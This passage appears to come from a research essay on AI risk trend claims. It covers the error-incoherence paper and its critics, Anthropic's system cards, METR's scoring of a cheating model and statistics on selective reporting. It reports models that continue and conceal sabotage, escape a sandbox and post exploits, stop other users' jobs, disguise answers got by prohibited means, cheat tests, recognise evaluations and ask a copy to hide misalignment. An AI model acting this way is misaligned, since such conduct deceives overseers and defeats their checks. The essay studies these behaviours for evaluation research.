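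The result is only 0.24, even though the model reversed its preference between attempts, because its average answer is undecided and indecision counts as bias. A model that answered (0.5, 0.5) every time would have the same bias and an error-incoherence of zero. If the two answers were (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), error-incoherence would be 0.70. If the model picked a different option each time instead of giving probabilities, it would be about 0.95, given the tiny constant that the paper adds to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The metric depends on how confident the answers are as well as on how much they vary. Hägele and colleagues asked the frontier models both for probabilities and for plain choices, and the trends looked similar. They also looked similar with the Brier score, which uses squared distances between probabilities and gives 0.26 for the first example.

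### Tasks and models

A bias needs a target, so the researchers mostly chose tasks with a definite right answer:

- **Exam questions.** GPQA contains difficult science questions, and MMLU covers general knowledge in 57 subjects. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples.
- **Coding.** In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix 500 real software problems, and unit tests check the results. Each model made 30 runs.
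- **Safety questions.** Language models had helped to create the wider collection, but the researchers used a subset written by humans. It covers matters such as self-preservation and whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. The target is the answer labelled as aligned, and each model gave 30 answers per question. In an open-ended version without options, the researchers converted the answers into vectors and measured only their spread, since this version has no target.
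- **A synthetic optimiser.** The researchers trained small models, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. These models produced their steps without random sampling, so the variation came from 4,096 different starting points.

The frontier models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. To study the effect of model size, the researchers used Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, and repeated the analysis with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. All of these models are now old.

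The coding measure has an odd property. If an agent passes a unit test in a fraction *p* of its runs, its error on that test is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence on a single test is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p}=p,$$

which is just the pass rate. An agent that improves from passing 20% of the time to 60% halves its failures and triples its error-incoherence. Over many tests, the metric is an average of the pass rates, weighted by how often each test fails. A rise can therefore mean that an agent now sometimes passes tests that it used to fail every time.

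### What rose and what fell

Hägele and colleagues' most consistent result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. For reasoning, they sorted questions by the model's average reasoning length and compared groups of equal size. On the coding tasks, where they counted actions, the size of the rise varied by model. It was steepest for o3-mini, which started with the lowest error-incoherence. That model did badly overall but scored better when it took more actions, so the link between error-incoherence and pass rates may explain part of its steep rise.

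Models also reason longer about harder questions, and they got more of those wrong. On GPQA, both bias and variance rose with reasoning length, but variance rose faster, so its share of the error grew. A commenter on the paper called the result trivial because harder tasks naturally cause more mistakes. It isn't quite trivial, because bias (consistent mistakes) also rose and could have risen faster than variance.

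To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although accuracy hardly differed. On the coding tasks, splitting by number of actions gave a similar result.

According to the abstract, the effect of reasoning length holds for all tasks and frontier models measured. For the multiple-choice safety questions, the researchers plotted only the question sets with noticeable trends in an appendix, and they describe the results as varied and sometimes noisier. They disclose this selection, but because it depends on the results, the word "all" is hard to defend for these questions. For the open-ended version, they plotted every question set, and with a few exceptions the answers varied more when the reasoning was longer.

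The results on model size are mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. As models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and stayed flat or rose on the hardest, a trend the researchers call noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in every group, while variance shrank more slowly on hard questions. Performance improved at every level of difficulty, and fastest on the hardest questions, the only ones where error-incoherence tended to rise. The pattern on GPQA was much the same. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also tended to rise with size in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.

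In the synthetic task, error-incoherence clearly rose with model size because larger models reduced bias much more than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. But part of the difference between small and large models arose because the small ones could no longer follow the correct path after a certain number of steps and got stuck, which reduced their variance and made them look more coherent.

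Two interventions lowered error-incoherence. Larger reasoning budgets, which let a model think for longer, improved performance and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Ensembling, which means averaging several answers to one question, had a stronger effect. The researchers drew 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and combined up to 32 at a time. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number combined, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world can't easily use this method, because it usually can't undo one attempt and try again.

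| Outcome variable | What increases | Direction | Risk claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence | Natural reasoning length or number of actions | Rises | Failures on long tasks look more like accidents than schemes |
| Bias and variance, separately | Natural reasoning length on GPQA | Both rise | Harder questions are riskier, whichever kind of failure one fears |
| Error-incoherence | Model size, easy questions | Falls | The remaining errors are more systematic, so consistent misbehaviour deserves relatively more attention |
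| Error-incoherence | Model size, hardest questions | Flat, or a noisy rise | Scale will not cure erratic failures |
| Error-incoherence | Model size, synthetic task | Rises | Models learn the right goal before they pursue it reliably |
| Total error | Model size, all these tasks | Falls | Larger models are safer |
| Error-incoherence | Reasoning budget | Falls slightly for most models | More deliberate thinking makes failures more predictable |
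| Error-incoherence | Number of answers averaged | Falls | Redundancy prevents accidents but leaves systematic errors in place |

Ensembling would sharply change the ratio in the two-answer example above, where the Brier score gives a squared bias of 0.50 and a variance of 0.18. Averaging nine such answers would cut the variance to 0.02, so total error would fall from 0.68 to 0.52, but the systematic share would rise from 74% to 96%. Judged by the ratio, the failures would look almost entirely like misalignment, even though the model would be the same and its combined answers would be better.

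Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion by dividing bias into two parts: the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. But they expect it to dominate in capable models when the objective is badly specified, because better models will close the first gap and lose their variance. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, which is a systematic failure, although their paper is about erratic ones.

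### The argument over the claims

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the paper uses "incoherence" to mean something much narrower than it ordinarily does. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost never wrong, yet it counts as extremely incoherent because variance makes up more than 99.9% of its error. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM was not reassured that the first model wouldn't pursue goals contrary to his interests.

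He also objected to the step from bias to misalignment. The small models in the synthetic task had a large bias because they were unable to follow the path, which is different from tending to pursue some other goal. He therefore thought the experiment provided approximately no evidence about superintelligent systems. This objection is convincing for the synthetic task, and it also applies to the exam questions. A model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry has a high bias, but probably because it has learned something false.

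One of the paper's authors replied in the comments, agreed with some of the criticism and promised revisions. The author conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. This is different from two other things people might mean by coherence, which are how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another. The author also accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

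A longer reply from the authors' side defended the research but apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had put together much more hastily than the paper, and announced changes to it. The reply said that people would indeed be much better off if a nearly perfect model's errors were mostly random, because any unintended goal would vary between copies of the model and over time. It also rejected RobertM's charge that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers (models that hide their real aims). A schemer consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want, so its failures would count as bias.

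RobertM replied to another commenter that a deceptive schemer would look "incoherent" but friendly as long as anyone was measuring it. The disagreement about scheming centers on this point. The authors' side is right that a schemer's harmful acts would register as bias if the test includes a situation in which it commits them. But if a schemer answers an exam honestly, the metric can detect only its ordinary mistakes. Most of the targets in this study are correct exam answers and passing unit tests, and the safety questions rely on what models report about themselves.

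David Johnston, a commenter, read the paper more sympathetically. He argued that if capabilities develop faster than alignment, a powerful system should know the best way to reach its wrong goal and take it every time, so its failures should be consistent. Mostly random failures would be evidence against that view. Johnston still considered the paper extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. Another commenter pointed out that varied behaviour can be deliberate, since the best strategy in many games is to choose moves at random.

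The part of the exchange that reveals most about risk trend claims was over how many experiments showed coherence increasing with model size. The abstract says that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM called this selective emphasis and at first wrote that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment, with three exceptions. Johnston objected that many of the comparisons had no clear direction. RobertM admitted his wording was sloppy and changed it to say that coherence was unchanged or increased in most experiments. He treated the upward slopes for Qwen3 as noise, so they count as "unchanged".

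In the longer reply, the authors' side said that the count depends on how one weighs the experiments. It counted three settings and found a robust rise in two, the synthetic task and the 2023 survey, and a mixed result in the third, Qwen3 on MMLU. RobertM thought that using the survey as evidence was unserious and that the synthetic task was uninformative about superintelligence, which left him with only the mixed result. He looked instead at the individual groups of questions and noted that Gemma 3 became more coherent with size on four of the five. Yet on the hardest MMLU questions alone, two of the three model families trend upwards. All of these counts are accurate, and none is obviously the right one.

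The current versions of the paper and blog post reflect the dispute unevenly. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" in its definition and abstract, but still uses plain "incoherence" in many places. Larger systems are "sometimes" more incoherent in one of its headings and "often" more incoherent in a figure caption. The conclusion about industrial accidents is still in the abstract. Hägele and colleagues are more careful in the revised blog post. They state that bias and variance both drop as models grow, and that the measure describes what errors look like rather than how often they occur. They call the relationship with intelligence inconsistent and the effect of length the most robust finding. They now describe the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where they previously wrote "evidence", and they have replaced a warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous with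 a section on the framework's limits.

### Whether length is the cause

RobertM thought the paper could honestly have reported its result on task length. A second critique on LessWrong disputes how much even that result shows. It focuses on whether the experiments reveal anything about the models and leaves aside whether the metric captures coherence.

The obvious confounder is difficulty, since models think longer about harder questions. The critic credits the paper for comparing long and short answers to the same question, but offers another explanation for why the long ones vary more. On many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify only one or two of the options, while a long chain can justify more. Long answers would then vary more because of how the question is built, whichever model answers it. The similar accuracy of long and short answers doesn't rule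 this out.

The correlation holds even if this objection is right, so an operator who sees an agent take far more steps than usual can still expect its errors to be less predictable. But the objection weakens the conclusion that long reasoning makes models erratic, or that more capable models will become erratic because people give them longer tasks.

The results on reasoning budgets also count against the idea that additional reasoning by itself makes errors more scattered, because a larger budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for most models. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets improve a model's ability to backtrack and correct itself, though they couldn't check this because the companies don't publish how the budgets work. Unusually long answers may often result from a model losing track of the problem and continuing to search.

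Another LessWrong response suggests that length could be a cause after all, because over thousands of tokens an agent loses track of instructions it read at the start. To test this, the response proposes that researchers take the failed runs and repeat the relevant instruction just before the decision that went wrong. If the agent then decides correctly, forgetting probably caused the error. But forgetting wouldn't always show up as incoherence. An agent that forgets the same instruction in every run, and so makes the same mistake each time, has an error-incoherence of zero.

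## Frontier models that look safer on one measure and riskier on another

The dispute over error-incoherence mostly concerned older models and questions with known answers. Companies must also choose which outcome to measure when they report on a new model, and their conclusions affect who may use it and how closely people monitor it.

### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity and withheld it from general release, largely because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic's accompanying safety report, *System Card* (2026), described it as the best-aligned model the company had released, on essentially every dimension the company could measure. In the same paragraph, the report said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic had released.

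The first claim rests on rates of bad behaviour in tests. The main test is an automated audit, in which one AI model invents a tempting situation and plays the user, and another scores how the tested model behaves. Anthropic ran about 2,300 sessions per model. Attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half. Another test started the model partway through a difficult job on a simulated production system, under time pressure and with no human to ask. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for instance because it gave up too early, and both rates were the lowest of any model tested.

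The word "essentially" covers some exceptions. Outside testers gave models AI safety research that already contained small acts of sabotage and asked them to continue it. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output didn't match its private reasoning, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. If the 65% applies to the early version, that version sabotaged the research covertly in about 8% of all cases and Opus 4.6 in 0.15%, a fiftyfold difference. The testers caution that a model would first have to start the sabotage itself, and they never saw Mythos Preview do that unprompted.

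The second claim is based on how much harm the model can do when it misbehaves. Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage with one bad action, and its work is often harder for users to follow. People also give it more autonomy and check on it less. In the formula for expected harm, the rate of misbehavior fell while severity and exposure rose.

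The incidents in the card illustrate what Anthropic meant. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its exploit on several public websites without being asked. Another early version, asked to stop one evaluation job, stopped similar jobs for all users. A third obtained an answer by a prohibited method and reasoned that its submission shouldn't look too accurate.

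Nearly all of these incidents involved early versions of the model, while the 0.3% figure is for the final version, so the two claims partly describe different models. The contrast between the two measures remains, because Anthropic found that even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. But Anthropic also attributes the increase in incidents partly to "incrementally worse behavior" in those early versions, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

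Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) sums up the second claim as a rating of "very low, but higher than for previous models". To reach this rating, Anthropic separately judged how likely the model was to attempt something seriously harmful and how likely an attempt was to get past monitoring and security. It then applied both judgements to six scenarios, such as sabotage of safety research or a model copying itself outside the company, and graded each reason for reassurance as weak or moderate.

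The rating is a judgement that takes into account Anthropic's confidence as well as the measured rates. Anthropic was less confident than with earlier models that this one would attempt none of the six scenarios, partly because a more capable model may be better at hiding its intentions. The rating can therefore rise even if nobody observes worse behaviour. That is reasonable for a company deciding how many safeguards it needs, but it means a higher rating may reflect more danger, less knowledge, or both.

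### The two measures in later models

Anthropic's later cards continue both series, though not on a common scale. In Anthropic's tests of behaviour, Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview, roughly as well as Opus 4.8, and better than all other earlier Claude models. The executive summary of the Mythos 5 card at first gave the alignment risk as "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the detailed section.

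Five days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, described the model's risk as very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the model's risk rating as very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

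Alignment, as measured by behaviour, improved up to Mythos Preview and then slipped a little. Risk was described as "very low" throughout. The accompanying comparisons with earlier models indicate that risk rose with Mythos Preview, but the later trend is unclear because the comparison group changed from all previous models to previous Sonnet models, and then to all models before Mythos Preview. None of these descriptions establishes whether Mythos 5 is more or less risky than Mythos Preview.

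In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes part of its assessment to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. New information about old models can evidently change how a company assesses a new one.

### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into a similar conflict while trying to measure capability. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates it. METR has over a hundred software tasks and pays experts to do most of them, to find out how long they take. It runs the model six times on each task and then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the model's chance of success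 from the human time *t*. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ this probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

In June 2026, METR tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model cheated, which METR defines as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR looks for such behaviour with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people review the flagged runs, and METR then has to decide how to score them.

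| Treatment of a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The estimates differ so much because the horizon depends on where the curve crosses 50%, and the suite has few tasks long enough to locate that point for a strong model. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. With an illustrative slope of β = 0.6, a model that succeeds on 45% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours, while one that succeeds on 85% has a horizon of about 290 hours. Rescoring some of the longest tasks can therefore multiply the horizon by about 25.

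Counting cheats as failures measures what the model achieved within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without cheating. If cheats count as successes, the score measures how often the model got a passing result by any means, so a model that finds a leaked answer to a day-long task gets credit for completing it.

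Discarding the attempts in which models cheated left METR without any data for several informative long tasks. It may also bias the result. If models cheat mainly when the honest solution is hard to find, as *Reward Hacking Benchmark* proposes, the discarded attempts are disproportionately ones that would have failed without cheating, and the estimated time horizon is too long.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. Even the standard figure depends on detecting cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It didn't think the model would enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR states that it changed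 no conclusions as a result.

The cheating rate is also a measure of risk, and by that measure GPT-5.6 Sol looks riskier. It had the highest detected rate of any public model that METR had evaluated on its ReAct harness, one of the programs METR uses to let models act on tasks. Under the standard method, every detected cheat lowers the time horizon, so a reader who judges danger by capability would find the model less dangerous because it cheated more. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

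METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence the cheating rate, so a comparison between two models is most reliable when both had the same instructions.

METR had reported similar behaviour in June 2025, when its post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described increasingly clear cases of systems trying to cheat their way to impossibly high scores on its tasks. How METR scored hacks may also have affected the result for GPT-5.4, which it added to its chart in April 2026. An AI-generated news article credited to Smith put that model at about 5.7 hours if hacks count as failures and higher if they don't, but this is weak evidence.

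### Tests that the model recognises

A low rate of misbehaviour in tests is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way in use. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *a* of its tests. It misbehaves in a fraction *v* of those and in a fraction *u* of the tests that it takes for real situations. The measured rate is then

$$m=(1-a)\,u+a\,v.$$

In a 2025 training run by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety group, the share of tests that the model recognised as tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. If a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real situations and in none that it recognises, this rise would cut the measured rate of misbehaviour from 9.8% to 7.9%. The model would look safer, although it would behave the same in situations it believes are real.

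Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs, in about 29% of transcripts from the main test suite, that the model was considering, without saying so, whether it was being tested. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all of these transcripts, the measured rate of misuse and deception would be only 29% below the rate in tests it believed were real situations. That difference is too small to explain a drop of more than half.

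But this calculation assumes that whether the model recognises a test is unrelated to whether it would otherwise misbehave. If it recognises exactly the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, a 29% recognition rate is enough to bring the measured rate of misbehaviour down to zero. There is some reason to worry about this, because Mythos Preview's open remarks that it might be in a test generally came in the most extreme scenarios or in ones designed to reveal that they were tests. Anthropic had also never applied the internal method to earlier models, so the 29% figure can't be used to tell whether recognition has increased.

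Anthropic's best evidence on this point comes from rerunning the tests with the internal signals of test recognition suppressed. Misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly through more cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, while deception and power-seeking changed little. This method comes close to measuring *u* directly. However, Anthropic did not use it in its most realistic tests, and has no direct evidence that it would expose a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

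Different measures of how well models recognize tests give conflicting results. The outside testers recorded how often three Claude models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test, and how accurately the models could tell real deployment data from a reproduction when asked.

| Model | Mentions a possible test | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (early version) | 12% | 78% |
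| Opus 4.6 | 0% | 76% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 66% |

Sonnet 4.6 mentioned tests most often but was the worst at identifying them. Opus 4.6 never mentioned them and was almost as good at identifying them as Mythos Preview. How often a model mentions tests is therefore a poor guide to whether it can recognize them. According to Transformer, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI cautioned that the model might be recognizing tests without saying so.

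*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects more broadly to that model's "very low" risk rating. It argues that some of the card's reassuring conclusions rest on evaluations or comparisons that the card's own findings put in doubt. It claims only that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because a company that catches and reports this would probably also catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become *more* concerned, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. This worry is plausible, because OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A falling rate of misbehavior therefore can't show on its own whether models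 are becoming safer. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell improvement from concealment, and an ordinary evaluation before release doesn't give them that access.

### Incidents without a denominator

Incidents in real use mostly avoid the problem of models recognising that they are being tested, and they sometimes reveal what tests miss. Before allowing wide internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a 24-hour round of alignment tests for the first time. The tests missed the most concerning behaviours because the worst behaviour was rare and very long working sessions were hard to imitate. These behaviours emerged only later, in monitored use.

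The Mythos Preview card claims that alignment is improving, based on the model's scores in behavioural tests, and that incidents are rising, based on the number of significant incidents in internal use. Anthropic describes an "increased rate of incidents", but the figure it gives, a few dozen, is a count rather than a rate. It attributes the increase mainly to wider use.

A count of incidents depends at least on how much people use the model, how often it misbehaves, and how many cases somebody notices. Suppose a company records 10 incidents in 100,000 sessions with an old model and 30 in 600,000 sessions with a new one. The count has tripled, but the recorded rate has halved, from 0.01% to 0.005%. If the company's monitoring caught half of the incidents with the old model and 90% with the new one, the true rate fell even further, from 0.02% to about 0.006%. Anthropic, for example, believes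 its own monitoring has improved since Opus 4.6.

Thirty incidents do more harm than ten of the same kind, however many sessions went well. The number of incidents is therefore the right measure of how much harm is happening, but it can't show whether the models have become worse.

The rates Anthropic does report depend on the denominator. Its monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, which are single responses by the model. A long coding session can contain hundreds of completions. With 200 per session, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to 2% of sessions, or fewer if some sessions contain several attempts. Anthropic reports cover-ups in less than one in a million whole transcripts, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

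OpenAI's "deployment simulation" measures how often models misbehave on the same set of tasks. It takes real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model respond instead. On coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something in about 0.25% of cases that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Such behaviour was more common than with GPT-5.5. Wider use can't explain this increase, so it is better evidence of worse behaviour than any raw count. But the simulation uses tasks that people gave the earlier model, so it will miss the additional danger if users trust the new one with longer and riskier jobs, as Anthropic's mountaineering analogy suggests.

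Tests built from past incidents can also make a new model look safer than it is. Anthropic took internal coding sessions in which either Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive, cut each off just before that point, and let both models choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets of sessions, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that in such tests, an equally dangerous new model would look safer if it misbehaved only in situations where the old models hadn't.

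## Selection from noise and selection among real trends

A team that measures many outcomes and reports only one can mislead readers even if every number is correct. The reported trend may be noise, because one measure out of twenty will often change enough by chance to look like a trend. Or the team may have picked one of several real trends that point in different directions. For the invented coding agent, for example, the rate of cheats per attempt rose while the share of cheats among passing programs fell. Statisticians have good defences against selection from noise, but these do almost nothing about selection among real trends.

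### Trends in pure noise

Suppose a new model is exactly as dangerous as the old one on every measure. A researcher who tests each measure at the 5% level has a 5% chance per test of a false positive, a significant difference where none exists. If the *m* measures are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1-0.95^m,$$

which is 22.6% for five measures, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty.

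Real measures usually overlap, which lowers these figures, but researchers also have other freedoms, which raise them. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 studies for each of several situations, starting from two groups of 20 people with no real difference between them. When the researcher had two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 and tested each outcome and their average, at least one test was significant in 9.5% of the studies. This is close to the 9.75% expected from two independent tests, because also testing the average made up for the overlap. If the researcher could also add ten people to each group after a nonsignificant result, the figure was 14.4%. Adding the option to adjust for gender raised it to 30.9%, and adding the option to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 60.7%. Even at a significance threshold of 1%, a researcher with all four freedoms found a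 significant result in 21.5% of the studies. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled in *False-Positive Citations* that the simulations convinced them such practices were seriously wrong.

Larger samples don't reduce the false-positive rate that results from choosing among outcomes. When Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated researchers who choose among ten uncorrelated outcomes, the rate was roughly 40%, as the formula predicts, whether each group had 30 people or 300. The significance test already allows for sample size, so each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive.

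In a dispute over AI risk, there is an audience for both directions. Let two camps search the same *m* independent measures, one for a significant rise and the other for a significant fall. When nothing changes, each measure has a 2.5% chance of a significant rise and a 2.5% chance of a significant fall. The chance that both camps find a result in their favour is therefore

$$1-2(0.975)^m+0.95^m.$$

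The chance that both camps succeed is 4.6% with ten measures and 15.3% with twenty. If each camp instead uses directional tests at the 5% level, which count a difference only if it points the predicted way, the chance rises to 15.1% with ten measures and 40.5% with twenty. *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining to detect rate of p-hacking* used directional tests in its simulations of unreported outcomes.

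Such a split is rarer when the measures are positively correlated, and impossible when the correlation is perfect. So noise is a poor explanation when two closely related measures both change significantly in opposite directions. The exception is measures that always move in opposite directions, such as the systematic and inconsistent shares of a model's error. These add up to 100%, so any chance rise in one is a fall in the other.

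### Few models, many runs

Many claims about risk trends rest on a handful of models, and more runs per model can't make up for having so few. Suppose the violation rate rises steadily across four models of increasing size. If size made no difference, each of the 4! = 24 possible orders of the four rates would be equally likely. One order rises throughout and one falls throughout, so the exact two-sided p-value of a perfect trend is 2/24, or 0.083. Giving each model more tasks would not change this p-value.

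The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, a reference table for this test, therefore has no entry for four pairs at the level equivalent to 5% two-sided. Five sizes can reach significance only if their order is perfect, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. In Lane's worked example in *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)*, five pairs are in perfect order except for one swap between neighbours, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.08.

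Extra runs settle whether these four models differ. But a claim about scale also covers models that nobody has trained yet, so the sample is the four models, however many times each is run. Models differ in their training data and in the random events of training as well as in size. A model that turned out unusually well behaved by luck will be well behaved in every new batch of tests. A second laboratory that tests the same four models will therefore reproduce the trend even if size had nothing to do with it, and would need to test new models to find out whether it did.

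A straight-line fit is less strict than the exact test. With four sizes, it is significant at the 5% level if the correlation exceeds 0.95. This assumes that deviations from the line are normally distributed, which four points are too few to check.

The freedom to choose an outcome makes it easier to find a trend that is only noise. With ten independent outcomes and four models, the chance that at least one outcome rises or falls in perfect order is $1-(22/24)^{10}$, or 58%. The chance that one outcome rises perfectly while another falls perfectly is 11%, and in that case those who say risk is rising and those who say it is falling each have a clean-looking graph.

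The limit applies to much of the published evidence. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, collected reported trends with model size for jailbreaks, sycophancy, deception and several other risks. Most of the comparisons involved two to five sizes from one family. Canale advises researchers to resample model sizes, as well as prompts and runs, when calculating uncertainty. The paper also calculates how much scatter a precise estimate allows when a quantity grows as $N^\alpha$, where *N* is the number of parameters. To estimate α to within ±0.1 from five sizes that span a hundredfold range, the measurements can scatter around the fitted curve by only about 11%. With eight sizes over a slightly wider range, they can scatter by about 19%.

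### Trends that are real and opposed

False trends may still be the smaller problem for AI risk. Each additional outcome is also another chance to detect a real change. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* models both effects of leaving outcomes unreported, the extra false positives and the extra power to detect real differences, and judging by its title, it reaches a milder conclusion than Simmons and colleagues did. The number of false trends among those selected depends on how many measures really changed. A model with ten times the parameters or training steps differs from its predecessor in so many ways that most measures probably do change at least a little, so researchers would mostly be choosing among real trends.

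More data strengthens the evidence for both trends in this kind of disagreement. The table shows the invented coding agent's two opposite trends for different numbers of tasks per version. Each value is the change from the first version to the last divided by its standard error, and values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

| Tasks per version | Cheats per attempt | Cheats per passing program |
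|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.9 | −1.8 |
| 1,000 | +2.7 | −5.6 |
| 10,000 | +8.6 | −17.8 |

A small study would find no significant trend in either direction, but a study of 1,000 tasks finds two, in opposite directions. Correcting for ten tests would raise the significance threshold to about 2.8 standard errors, which both trends would exceed with fewer than 1,100 tasks.

Canale reports a real case of the same kind, using data from an earlier experiment. Howe and colleagues had turned eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. They then trained the classifiers on examples that an attacker had altered to fool them. Canale asked how much of this training each size needed to keep attacks from succeeding more than 10% of the time while losing no more than two points of ordinary accuracy. All 16 spam classifiers, two per size, reached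 the target.

| Cost of reaching the target | Growth with model size *N* | Smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | $N^{0.60}$ | About 33 times as much |
| Training examples | $N^{-0.42}$ | About a twelfth |
| Share of the computation used for pre-training | $N^{-0.40}$ | About a tenth |

The changes in the right-hand column follow from the fitted curves over a 340-fold range of model sizes. Larger models needed fewer examples, but each example took more computation to process. A security team with a fixed computing budget would conclude that robustness gets harder to achieve as models grow. A team that has to pay people to write examples might conclude the opposite, as would a company that sets its safety budget as a percentage of its training budget.

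Noise doesn't explain the disagreement. The 95% interval for the first exponent is 0.42 to 0.78, or 0.30 to 0.89 after Canale widened it to allow for eight simultaneous analyses. Both intervals exclude 0 and 1. An exponent above 0 means the total computation required rises with *N*. Since every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text, pre-training computation grows in proportion to *N*, so an exponent below 1 means the share falls. Any exponent between 0 and 1 therefore makes the two outcomes move in opposite directions, even if nobody chose a poor measure.

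The result on training examples is less certain because the training procedure varied with model size. The smallest models had 60 rounds of training and the largest had 5, and the attacks used in training got stronger over the rounds. Larger models were therefore trained on strong attacks after fewer examples, which may explain part of the fall.

Canale labels the overall result "scaling helps", which the framework defines as the cost growing more slowly than the budget. The label is correct by that definition, but a reader who sees only the label is unlikely to guess that the cost grew about 33-fold.

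### The argument against a selective trend claim

The case against trusting a risk trend claim built on one selected outcome has three premises:

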